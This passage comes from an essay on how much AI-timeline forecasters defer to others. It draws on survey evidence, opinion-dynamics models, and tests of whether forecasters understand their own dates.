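Another reader could not remember choosing "inside view" on the form, but thought it likely. Looking back, the reader described having, instead of an inside view, doubts about other people's methods, a loose way of weighing their forecasts, and strong intuitions shaped at least as much by peers as by the evidence. Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced those intuitions, although the reader would have given both forecasts less weight if seeing them for the first time. This is one person's recollection, but the survey could not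 have detected such a mistake.

Prestige and self-selection probably both raised the count for "my own view", so the survey is better evidence of which forecasters these forum users had in mind than of how many users had independent impressions. Nobody seems to have run another survey of deference on AI timelines since, so even the list of names is four years old and predates METR's time horizons and AI 2027. Kokotajlo would probably rank higher today, but that is a guess.

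### Deference at second hand

Even a perfectly honest answer usually names only the last person in a chain. Suppose Anna's independent impression is that AGI will arrive in 2030, Carl's is 2045 and Dina's is 2060. Anna listens to nobody. Carl puts 70% of his weight on Anna's forecast and 30% on his own impression, so he reports

0.7 × 2030 + 0.3 × 2045 = 2034.5.

Dina has never heard of Anna. She puts 70% of her weight on what Carl reports and 30% on her own impression, which gives

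0.7 × 2034.5 + 0.3 × 2060 ≈ 2042.

Anna supplies 49% of Dina's forecast (70% of 70%). Dina's own impression supplies 30% and Carl's only 21%, although Dina would name Carl if asked whom she defers to.

If all three filled in Clarke's questionnaire, Anna would name herself, Carl would name Anna and then himself, and Dina would name Carl and then herself. "My own view" would get three mentions, and Anna and Carl would get one each. Yet Anna's impression has a weight of 73% in the average of the three reported dates. That average is about 2035 or 2036, whereas the average of the three impressions is 2045.

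Asking more people doesn't necessarily make a forecast more independent. Suppose Emil gives 30% of the weight to his own impression and the rest to Dina's forecast. Anna then supplies 34% of his forecast. If he instead splits the 70% equally between Dina and Carl, Anna's share rises to 42%, because Carl is closer to her in the chain.

Clarke suspected that the survey had missed this kind of deference. Some of the people named less often were probably themselves deferring to Cotra or someone else near the top of the list. If so, the variety of names is weaker evidence against the original worry than it first seems.

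Direct answers can be wrong in the other direction, overstating deference, when people defer to each other. Suppose two colleagues have initial impressions of 2030 and 2060, and each gives equal weight to their own impression and the other's current forecast. They settle on 2040 and 2050. Each would say that half of their forecast is their own, but the true share is two-thirds, because the other's forecast partly reflects their own impression. They may mistake that overlap for confirmation.

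### When a crowd that talks to itself can be right

In real communities people talk repeatedly, and their influence runs along many chains at once. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of this in 1974. Everyone starts with an opinion. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the current opinions of the people they listen to, which may include themselves. If T is the table of weights and p(t) is the list of opinions after round t, then

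p(t) = T p(t − 1).

Here is what happens to Anna, Carl and Dina under this rule, with the same weights as before.

| Round | Anna | Carl | Dina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2030 | 2045 | 2060 |
| 1 | 2030 | 2034.5 | 2049.5 |
| 2 | 2030 | 2031.4 | 2039.0 |
| 3 | 2030 | 2030.4 | 2033.6 |
| 5 | 2030 | 2030.0 | 2030.5 |

After five rounds, all three give practically the same date, and all of it comes from Anna. In the earlier calculation, she supplied only 49% of Dina's forecast. Her share is larger here because Carl and Dina now put 30% on their own latest opinion, which already contains Anna's, instead of on their initial impression. This is a good reason to follow Aird's advice and keep the two numbers separate, since people who remember their independent impression and return to it each time can't lose it in conversation.

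The people in DeGroot's model never notice when they hear the same information again. Real people do only slightly better. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) cites experiments on networks of three people, where subjects updated fairly well in some circumstances but had trouble with repeated observations and with indirect information of uncertain origin. Keeping track of who told whom is nearly impossible on a forum with thousands of users.

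Golub and Jackson asked when such a crowd would still arrive at the truth. They assumed that each person starts with the true answer plus some random error, and that these errors are independent and average out to zero. If the opinions settle into a consensus, it is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and each person's weight is their influence. People have more influence when other influential people trust them. A person's influence is the sum of their listeners' influence, with each listener's influence multiplied by the share of attention they give that person.

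They call a society "wise" if its consensus converges to the truth as the society grows. They prove that this happens if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero. Otherwise, that person's error never averages out, however many people join.

In a hypothetical forum with 100 members and one famous forecaster, each member gives half of their attention to the forecaster and half to themselves, while the forecaster listens equally to all 100 members and to themselves. When attention is mutual and people split it equally, as here, a person's influence is their number of links, including the one to themselves, divided by the sum of everyone's links. The forecaster has 101 of the 301 links, or 34% of the influence, and an ordinary member has less than 1%. With a million members, the forecaster would still have a third. This forecaster is unusually attentive, and one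 who listened to nobody would end up with all of the influence, like Anna.

Together, Clarke's ten people can do the same harm. Golub and Jackson show that a society can't be wise if everyone gives at least some fixed share of attention, directly or through others, to a group that stays small while the society grows. This holds even if nobody defers completely.

A community that listens to ten people won't necessarily be badly wrong. If the ten know far more than everyone else, giving them extra weight can produce a better forecast than treating all members equally, at least in a community of realistic size. The theorem implies only that their errors won't average out. Its assumption about errors is the bigger problem for AI timelines. Todd's comparison showed that forecasters tend to underestimate AI progress, and when most of a crowd starts out wrong in that direction, even a perfectly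 balanced network will settle on a date that is too late.

The model also assumes that everyone has an opinion at the start, but many people have no AI timeline until someone tells them one. *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2021) changes the model so that people without an opinion adopt the first one they hear and start averaging only later. Your influence then depends largely on how many people first hear of the subject through you, and on how well connected those people are. In the worst networks, which Banerjee and colleagues call "belief dictatorships", the consensus reflects one person's starting opinion almost entirely, even though nobody is especially popular.

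Such extremes are probably rare. Banerjee and colleagues also describe large classes of realistic networks that combine opinions almost perfectly. They simulated how opinions would spread through the real social networks of 75 Indian villages, and on average 22.4% of the information was lost. When the people who started with opinions were close together in the network, the loss rose to 34.4%. These percentages don't carry over to timelines, because villages differ from internet forums, but starting with opinions from a close group may matter there too. The early AGI forecasters mostly knew one another, and the people who introduce newcomers to the subject may have more influence over its timelines than their reputations suggest. Clarke came to a similar view from the survey, remarking that someone who talked to lots of people about timelines could probably shift the community's beliefs.

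### What studies of the AI safety community add

We can't tell how closely these models fit without knowing how people form their views. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, studied how the AI safety community forms its beliefs through its forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

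Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a society, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and starts following the forums. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety papers from the same forums after work. This student could honestly say in Clarke's survey that they defer to nobody. They have read the arguments and perhaps thought hard about them, but the community chose which arguments they read and in what order. Ahmed and colleagues describe how this can happen, but don't measure how often it does or how much it has changed anyone's timeline.

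Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, draws on their work to describe a field that relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. Navaie's own evidence concerns alignment research, not timelines. None of the ten alignment papers in a pilot study cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. The sample is very small, and Navaie alone classified the papers. Still, researchers who build on unchecked results are trusting the authors, and few would think to mention this if asked whom they defer to.

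Interviews with people in the field suggest less uniformity. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how advanced AI might go wrong and what the community should do about it. The interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than they had expected. The questions were about risk and strategy, so agreement about timelines could be higher or lower. The interviews don't contradict Ahmed and colleagues, since people can share sources and habits of thought and still reach different conclusions, but they make it harder to believe that the whole field repeats the opinions of a few leaders.

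### A better questionnaire

A new survey could avoid several of the problems with Clarke's by asking for more than names. Nobody has yet tried out the questions proposed below.

| Question | Reason for asking |
|---|---|
| In what year does the chance of this milestone (defined in full) reach 50%? | People who mean different things by "AGI" can't be compared. |
| What year would you give if you ignored what everyone else believes? You may answer that you have no such view. | The gap between the two dates gives a first estimate of how much the person defers. |
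| Where did you first come across a date for this milestone? | The first date someone heard may still affect them after they have forgotten it. |
| Divide 100 points between your own impression and the people whose opinions affected your date. Which of their forecasts did you use? | Points record weights, which a ranking leaves out, and the second part catches people who use an old forecast. |
| Whose data and whose model did you use, and which inputs did you change? | Someone may have put their own numbers into a borrowed model. |
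| If the person with the most points moved their date back ten years and gave no reason, how far would yours move? | The answer checks the points. |

Someone who gave Cotra 70 points should be willing to move their forecast by about seven years if she moved hers by ten. If they say they wouldn't move it at all, they may have misjudged the points, or they may have given her credit for arguments that persuaded them. Researchers can't distinguish persuasion from deference if their survey asks only for names.

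People should give their own impression before they see any names, since a list of famous forecasters might remind them of those forecasters' dates. The form should also make it easy to admit to having no view. Clarke suggests letting people say that they don't know whom to defer to, and listing this option first may make it less embarrassing to choose. Neither measure helps with influences that people are unaware of, so some respondents should also have to explain their forecasts, as a check on their self-reports.

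An open survey link on a forum attracts the people who most want to answer. A better method would be to list a group first, such as the staff of certain organisations or everyone who attended a conference, then invite a random sample and publish how many replied. The results would then describe a known group, even if a small one.

To find indirect deference, the researchers would need to put the same questions to the people respondents name, then to the people they name in turn, until few new names appear. They could then multiply the weights along each chain and add up the chains that lead to the same person, as in Anna's case. If some people defer to each other in a loop, the researchers would have to solve for all the shares together. The extra work should be manageable, because a handful of names came up far more often than the rest in Clarke's survey. Ordinary respondents could stay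 anonymous, since nobody else's chain runs through them. But anyone whom others name would have to be identified, and a well-known forecaster may be reluctant to say in public how much of their famous date came from someone else.

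## Testing how well people understand their own forecasts

Researchers can test how well forecasters understand their own timelines by having them explain the forecast, work with it and argue against it. Asking them whether they understand it is of little use, because people are poor judges of how well they understand something.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

*The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), describes 12 studies of this kind of overconfidence. In the first, 16 graduate students at Yale rated how well they understood 48 things, including zips, locks and flush toilets, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how a few of these work and rated their understanding again. They also answered questions that require real understanding, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying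 forwards. Their ratings fell as they found out how little they could explain.

Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People's ratings fell less when they had to name the capitals of countries, and hardly at all when they had to describe how to bake cookies or retell the plot of a film. This may be because people can easily check whether they know a capital or a recipe, whereas an explanation can always go deeper and people seldom have to give one. Rozenblit and Keil also suspected that people confuse what they know with what they could work out by looking at the object.

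A timeline involves both kinds of knowledge. The date is a fact that anyone can remember, but the reasons for it are an explanation of how AI will progress until then. Someone who has seen METR's chart dozens of times, and can easily look it up, may feel that they understand why it leads to 2030.

Experts can also overestimate their own understanding. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil (2016) found that educated people overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own university subject. They had forgotten a lot of the detail without noticing. A forecaster who studied Cotra's report closely in 2021 could now overestimate how well they can explain it for the same reason.

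Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013) applied the idea to politics in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. In their first experiment, 198 Americans rated their support for and understanding of policies such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After explaining in detail how two of the policies would work, they rated their understanding lower and their opinions were more moderate. In a second experiment, people who listed reasons for their opinion instead of explaining the policy did not become more moderate. In a third, people who had explained a policy were less likely to donate to a group campaigning on it.

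Later experiments reproduced only part of this result. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343, in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (2021). People again felt that they understood a policy less well after trying to explain it, but their opinions stayed as extreme as before.

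Explaining a timeline should therefore make forecasters more modest about their understanding, but there is no good reason to expect it to change their dates. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on timelines, though it would be easy. An interviewer could ask people to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, explain how AI will get from its present abilities to the milestone by their median date, and then rate their understanding again. The interviewer should ask how AI will get there, not only why they believe it will, because people can list reasons for a belief without noticing gaps in their understanding.

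### Five tests

The tests below are ordered from easiest to hardest. This order is a judgement, since nobody has tried the tests on a group of forecasters.

| Test | Sample question | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| State the argument | How do you get from what AI can do today to your date? | "Progress is exponential." |
| Give the reasons behind its premises | Why do you expect the doubling time to stay at six months? | "That's what the chart shows." |
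| Name cruxes | What could you learn in the next year that would move your date by at least five years? | "If progress slowed down." |
| Say how the date moves if one input changes | What would your date be if the doubling time were nine months? | "Later." |
| State the opposing case | Why do some well-informed people expect AGI after 2060? | "They don't understand exponentials." |

Take an imaginary forecaster, Ruth. In December 2026 she predicts that by the middle of 2031 AI will be able to complete software projects that take a skilled person a working year, or 2,000 hours. She assumes that the best AI can now do four-hour tasks and that this time horizon doubles every six months. (These are round numbers, not current measurements.)

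Ruth has to state her argument in enough detail for a listener to work out the date. Going from four hours to 2,000 takes about nine doublings, which take four and a half years at six months each. Saying only that "progress is exponential" would be accurate, but it fits 2028 and 2050 equally well. Anyone who has heard the argument recently can pass this test, so it mainly identifies people who remember only a date.

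Giving reasons for the premises is harder. If asked why she uses a six-month doubling time, Ruth could say that METR's long-run doubling time is only slightly longer and that recent models have improved faster. She would also have to explain why the trend should last for nine more doublings and why 2,000 hours is the right threshold. Every reason has premises of its own, so the questioner should decide beforehand how many times to ask "why" about each premise, perhaps twice. "I'm guessing" is a good answer if it is true. When Cotra admitted how little she had looked into algorithmic progress, she showed that she knew which premise was weak, which someone who had only heard her date could not have known.

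A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question. A useful crux is one that people can't answer yet but could. "If progress slowed down" hardly counts, because it is nearly the same as saying that AI will arrive later. Ruth's crux might be whether AI that does well on METR's neatly defined tasks will do as well on messy projects where nobody has written down what counts as success. If it won't, she would put her date ten years later. To find this crux, she has to compare how much each of her premises affects her date, and some matter surprisingly little. If today's horizon were two hours or eight instead of four, her date would move by only six months.

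People can name a crux because it sounds sensible, even if it would never change their minds. The next test makes it harder to get by on sensible-sounding answers because it asks for numbers. Ruth could be asked how her date would change if the doubling time were nine months, or if the required horizon were ten times longer. In the first case, her nine doublings would take 81 months and her date would move to the autumn of 2033. In the second, she would need 3.3 more doublings, which would add 20 months at her original doubling time. "A couple of years later" would be a good answer to either question, while "a few weeks" or "twenty years" would suggest that she doesn't know how her forecast works. Someone with a timelines model open in a browser can change the input and read off the result, so the questioner should ask for a guess first.

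Recent events can provide real questions of this kind. AI mastered three-hour software tasks in April 2026, months before most forecasters had expected, and anyone with a date for AGI should have been able to say whether that changed it, and by how much. They may reasonably leave the date unchanged, for instance if they think AI will master software long before it masters the last of the other occupations. But they should then be able to name some other development that would change the date.

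The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the hardest test in 2011 and called it the "ideological Turing test", after Alan Turing's idea of judging a machine by whether people can tell it from a human in conversation. Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had said that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives could not explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, suggested joining five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six and vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would then take the same test, posing as a libertarian.

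Ruth could write the case for expecting AGI after 2060, and judges who hold that view could try to tell her text from five written by people who share it. She passes if, over many attempts, they pick hers no more often than the one time in six expected from guessing. A simpler test is to ask people who hold the view whether they accept her summary of it, much as each side summarised the other's case in an adversarial collaboration on AI risk. "They don't understand exponentials" fails because it describes the people, not their argument. A better summary might say that AI's success on tests often doesn't carry over to real work, that investment in computing power can't keep growing at its present rate, and that a few stubborn tasks can delay the automation of a whole occupation. Someone who expects AGI after 2060 should have to do the same for Ruth's view.

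Someone could pass the test by using the right vocabulary without understanding the view, so it helps if the judges can ask Ruth questions. People also expect AGI late for different reasons, and judges may reject a fair account of scepticism that differs from their own. The judges should therefore share the particular view that Ruth is trying to present.

Anyone can now have a language model write fluent answers to the questions in the table, so a written test taken at home doesn't measure much. Follow-up questions in a conversation are harder to prepare for. Graders should check whether the answers follow from the forecaster's own premises. Where possible, they shouldn't see the forecast date, since they may be lenient with forecasts they agree with. A forecaster who scores well may still have had help arriving at the date.

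### Asking for the same belief twice

Another test is to ask for the same belief in two forms and compare the answers. Ruth's median for when AI can do year-long projects is the middle of 2031. Half an hour later, the questioner could ask her for the chance that AI still can't do them at the end of 2034. Any answer above 50% would contradict her median.

Cruxes offer another way to do this. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 70% chance that success on tidy tasks carries over to messy ones. If it does, she gives an 80% chance of reaching her milestone by the end of 2034, and if it doesn't, 20%. Her overall chance has to be

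0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%.

If she says 85% when asked directly, at least one of her four numbers is wrong. The questioner can notice this without knowing anything about AI. But the test doesn't show which number is wrong, and someone with no real understanding of the subject can still pass it by being good at arithmetic.

In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success to grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of December, doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but when asked for that date, the median expert said 2030. Superforecasters expected almost the same progress by the end of 2026 and gave 2028 for eight hours. The public expected three hours by the end of 2026 and gave 2037 for eight. The two medians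 in each group may not come from the same people, and an expert could reasonably expect the trend to slow down. Still, anyone who gave both of the experts' median answers should be able to explain what they think will slow it.

### The AI Impacts survey

The best-known inconsistency in timeline forecasts comes from an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts. It covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues the year before, about 15% of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2025) reports the results. The combined forecast of 1,714 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When 774 researchers were asked about machines that could take over every occupation, their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

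The two dates would be in the wrong order if they belonged to one forecast, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job. The blogger thezvi asked in *AI Impacts Survey* whether the researchers really expected AI that outperforms people at everything to go mostly unused for several generations. He suspected that they were "choosing not to think about this too hard".

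But the two dates come from different people. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some participants about tasks and others about occupations. None of them is on record as believing both dates, and they might have noticed the problem if they had seen the questions side by side. The gap shows that the researchers' answers are very sensitive to wording. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two sets of researchers probably had similar views to begin with, and many of them would presumably have given a very different date if asked the other question.

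Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. After thinking about such a job, people may well give a later date for all jobs. That date may also be a more careful answer, so we can't tell from the wording effect alone which date to believe.

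Some respondents may also have read "full automation" as meaning that machines have actually replaced workers, even though both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues study AGI forecasts, and even they describe the later estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

The earlier date fits better with what respondents thought about their own fields. AI Impacts asked them how much of the distance to human-level performance their area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 more years. The direct forecasts were 24 years for every task and 93 for every occupation. The comparison is rough, because human-level performance in one area is easier to reach than in all areas, and the calculation ignores any acceleration.

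The format of the answer also made a big difference. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone. The others gave the chance of reaching it within a fixed number of years. For machines that beat people at every task, the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) in the first format and 34 years away (2057) in the second. Each person kept the same format throughout, to avoid confusion, so this too was a difference between groups.

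Some survey respondents contradicted themselves. Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 206 of 2,752 respondents, about one in 13, because their probabilities fell for later dates. The chance that something has happened by 2043 can't be lower than the chance that it has happened by 2033. They also dropped answers from 67 people whose probabilities added up to 100%, which suggests they were dividing 100% among the dates. These mistakes probably reflect how people read the question more than how well they understand AI.

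Only 7.6% of the respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. AI Impacts reasonably takes this as a sign that people with strong opinions did not dominate the sample, but it also means that most respondents were probably making up a date on the spot. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, accepts that the experts' predictions are often inconsistent and says people should treat them as rough estimates.

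The gap has persisted in every round, including the newest one, for which Portfolio gives the figures.

| Survey | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

By late 2024 the gap was the smallest so far, but the researchers who ran the survey still could not explain it. The changes between rounds are also puzzling. From 2022 to 2023, the dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song, moved only one year earlier on average, while the date for every task moved 13 years earlier and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. It's hard to believe that many respondents worked out the distant dates from the nearer ones, although distant dates have more room to move and some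 people may have concluded that the last steps would be quicker than they had thought.

Wording can affect beliefs about AI risk even more than beliefs about timelines. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were lower by a factor of almost a million after they saw examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts notes that, as far as Grace knows, this effect has been seen only once, and doubts that it would be as large among AI researchers.

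### What AI experts have heard of

None of these surveys asked the experts to explain anything. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came a little closer by asking 111 AI experts how well they knew some basic ideas about AI safety. That survey covered beliefs about risk and included a question about when people should build AGI, but it didn't ask the experts to forecast when AGI will be built.

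Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 PhD students and about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and found most of the AI safety researchers through a fellowship in Cambridge. The respondents rated their knowledge of each term on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well".

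| Term | Meaning | Had at most heard of it | Knew it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI that is more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The idea that AIs with different goals would seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
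| Coherent extrapolated volition | The idea that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or better. The 63% who knew least about it included people who had heard of the term but knew nothing more, so more than 37% of the experts had heard of it. Many were also unfamiliar with specialised terms from ordinary machine learning. For example, 41% had either never heard of Markov random fields, a type of statistical model, or had heard of them but knew nothing more.

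Experts who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. People who knew instrumental convergence better tended to agree less that others overstate the risk of catastrophe, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

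Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it. That may be so, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety. The correlations include the safety researchers, who know the terms because of their job and probably took that job because they were worried. Only seven of them seem to have answered the questions about beliefs, since their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh. But only about 23 people in the whole survey knew instrumental convergence well, so even seven could affect the correlations.

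The larger problem is that knowing a term shows only that someone has come across an idea, not that they understand it. The experts rated their own knowledge without having to explain anything, and Rozenblit and Keil found that people lower such ratings after trying to explain what they know. People can also be familiar with an idea without knowing its name. Most of the experts were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much the same idea.

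Field also tested whether reading an argument would change the experts' minds. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. One was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on the difficulty of giving AI the right goals. Another came from Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of new technologies, and a third from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes very rapid AI progress in the near future. The fourth, a news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction, served as a comparison.

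Their answers shifted slightly towards more concern, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Field sees this as a sign that people hold firm and coherent worldviews, but the experiment was too small to establish that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. An extract that takes less than five minutes to read is also a weak test of whether arguments can persuade experts.

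The respondents' written comments are better evidence of their understanding than the scores are. One complained that the text "extrapolate[d] naively" from a set of data points and assumed that progress would never reach a plateau. This person had found the premise the argument depended on and given a reason to doubt it. That would count as a good answer in most of the five tests, but the familiarity scale could not have measured it.

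## What depth of understanding shows about independence

How well a forecaster explains a timeline doesn't reliably show whether they worked it out alone. People can learn to defend a date they took from someone else, and some people who reached a date by themselves can't explain how. How much an explanation reveals about the origin of a forecast depends on how common these two cases are.

### How far an explanation changes the odds

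Imagine 100 people with AI timelines, of whom 30 formed their view independently and 70 deferred to someone. When asked, 90% of the independent people explain their date well, and so do 40% of the deferrers. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

| | Explain well | Explain badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formed the view independently | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Deferred | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Everyone | 55 | 45 | 100 |

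Of the 55 people who explain their date well, 27 formed it independently. A good explanation therefore raises the chance that someone is independent from 30% to 49%, so they are still slightly more likely to have deferred. Of the 45 who explain their date badly, only three are independent, so a poor explanation lowers the chance to about 7%.

In this example, a poor explanation is stronger evidence of deference than a good explanation is of independence. A deferrer is six times as likely as an independent person to explain badly (60% against 10%), while an independent person is only 2.25 times as likely as a deferrer to explain well (90% against 40%). The gap exists because the example assumes that independent people rarely explain badly and that deferrers often explain well. Different assumptions can weaken or reverse it.

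| Independent people who explain well | Deferrers who explain well | Chance of independence after a good explanation | After a poor one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 49% | 7% |
| 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |
| 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
| 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% |

In the last row, it is the good explanation that changes the odds sixfold. A forum where everyone has read the same arguments may be closer to the second row, and a group of engineers who judge by experience and seldom write down their reasons may be closer to the third. The results also depend on how many people in the group are independent. If 60 out of 100 were independent instead of 30, someone who gave a good explanation in the original example would be 77% likely to be independent.

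Passing five tests of understanding largely provides the same evidence of independence five times, because a deferrer who has studied a source closely enough to state its argument will probably also know its premises and weak points. If each pass multiplied the odds by 2.25, a forecaster who passed all five would have a 96% chance of being independent, but that figure is too high because it treats the passes as separate evidence.

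### Learning the reasons after the date

Some communities expect people who are contradicted to either argue their case or change their mind. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, the sequel to his post on deference, Benson-Tilsen points out that this makes it hard to admit to deferring, because people have no arguments of their own for a judgement they borrowed. Someone who borrowed their forecast date from others has to leave the community, pretend to have a coherent position, or do a lot of research whenever someone challenges them. Those who do the research may end up explaining the date very well, even though they originally took it from someone else.

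Benson-Tilsen has also mentored many newcomers to AI safety. He saw them ask established experts at workshops what was important and what to work on, and he never found a way to make them see that they were "downloading a consensus to defer to". Newcomers who adopt conclusions this way and then spend a few years reading the arguments may sincerely remember the arguments as the reason they believe them.

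Studying the arguments for a date after choosing it can still test the date, as long as the person would have given it up if the arguments had turned out to be weak. Kokotajlo chose the date in AI 2027 before most of the modelling, but the modelling later helped to change his mind. Someone who keeps reading until they find a good argument for the date they already have may explain it equally well, although no argument they found could have changed their mind.

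Practice also makes people sound independent. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman discusses how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. Quick, smooth answers may suggest that an expert has already thought about the objections, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also answer this way. A forecaster who has defended the same date in public for years will be fluent even if someone else first came up with it.

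It is easiest to learn a community's arguments from inside it. In Field's survey, which was mostly about risk, the safety researchers knew the safety terms best and also disagreed most strongly that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". Their average agreement was 1.9 on a five-point scale, against 3.2 for academics. These few researchers may have joined the field because they already expected AGI fairly soon. But if people pick up both the arguments and the dates from their colleagues, knowing the arguments is partly a sign of belonging to the group. The same applies to a university department where everyone can recite the arguments that current methods will fail.

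### Understanding a source well enough to share its mistakes

People can also understand a forecast perfectly and still add nothing to it. In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett imagines two ways of telling a chicken's sex, one from its head movements and one from its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and everyone applies them correctly. Dawn judges from a chicken's head movements that it is female, while millions of other people judge from its strut that it is male.

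An onlooker should think the two answers equally likely. The millions may never have met, and each may have discovered the method alone, but they all judge this chicken by its strut, so they were always going to give the same answer and would all be wrong if the strut were misleading.

Forecasters who extend the same trend with the same formula are in a similar position. Cotra and Davidson both greatly underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. A reader who had mastered either report could have shown independent understanding by explaining in detail how the assumed growth led to a date, but would have repeated the same error and arrived at a date that was much too late.

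Experts who think alike can make the same mistakes even if each decides alone. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, compares ten identical experts who each decide alone to one person checking the same evidence ten times. Experts who learned the same skills from the same people at the same institution will probably see a problem in much the same way, even if they don't consult one another.

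### Sound judgement that people can't explain

Goldman counts skill as part of expertise. An expert knows a lot, and also knows where to look and what to do to answer a new question. People can have a skill without being able to describe it. An engineer who has trained dozens of AI models might correctly sense that an impressive test result won't carry over to real work, but be unable to say what that sense is based on. She would do badly if asked to explain her timeline, even though she hadn't taken it from anyone else.

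Benson-Tilsen thinks someone may be deferring if they can't easily recall the arguments for a judgement, the cruxes, or any specific doubts about the evidence. He says these signs are "certainly not proof" of deference, since people can hold firm opinions of their own that they have never put into words. They can also have a "vague blob of cruxes" that is partly intuition and partly deference. He suggests that people who are unsure which they have should say so. Making them invent reasons on the spot would be a mistake, because those reasons would hide both the intuition and the deference.

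A good track record could show that the engineer's intuition is sound. Goldman gives the example of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, which only experts can predict today, though anyone there that day will be able to see whether they were right. People can check forecasts of AI milestones in the same way once the date has passed. But a good record is evidence of accuracy, not independence, because someone who copies every forecast from an excellent forecaster will have the same record.

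### When a follower's agreement adds evidence

Goldman's best-known example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They are exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who has already heard him learns nothing from hearing them agree. The same is true of people who adopt a view whenever a small elite agrees on it. Clarke has a similar worry about ten people setting everyone's timelines.

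To find out when a follower's agreement does count, Goldman compares how likely it is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. For a leader and one follower, the strength of their combined evidence is

When one forecaster (the leader) believes a claim and another (the follower) agrees, the strength of their combined evidence is the product of two ratios. The first is the probability that the leader would believe the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the leader would believe it if it were false. The second is the same ratio for the follower's agreement, given that the leader already believes the claim. If the follower would be equally likely to agree with the leader whether the claim were true or false, the second ratio is 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence.

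The first bracket is the value of the leader's opinion alone. The follower adds to that value only if the second bracket is greater than 1, meaning the follower is more likely to agree with the leader when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong.

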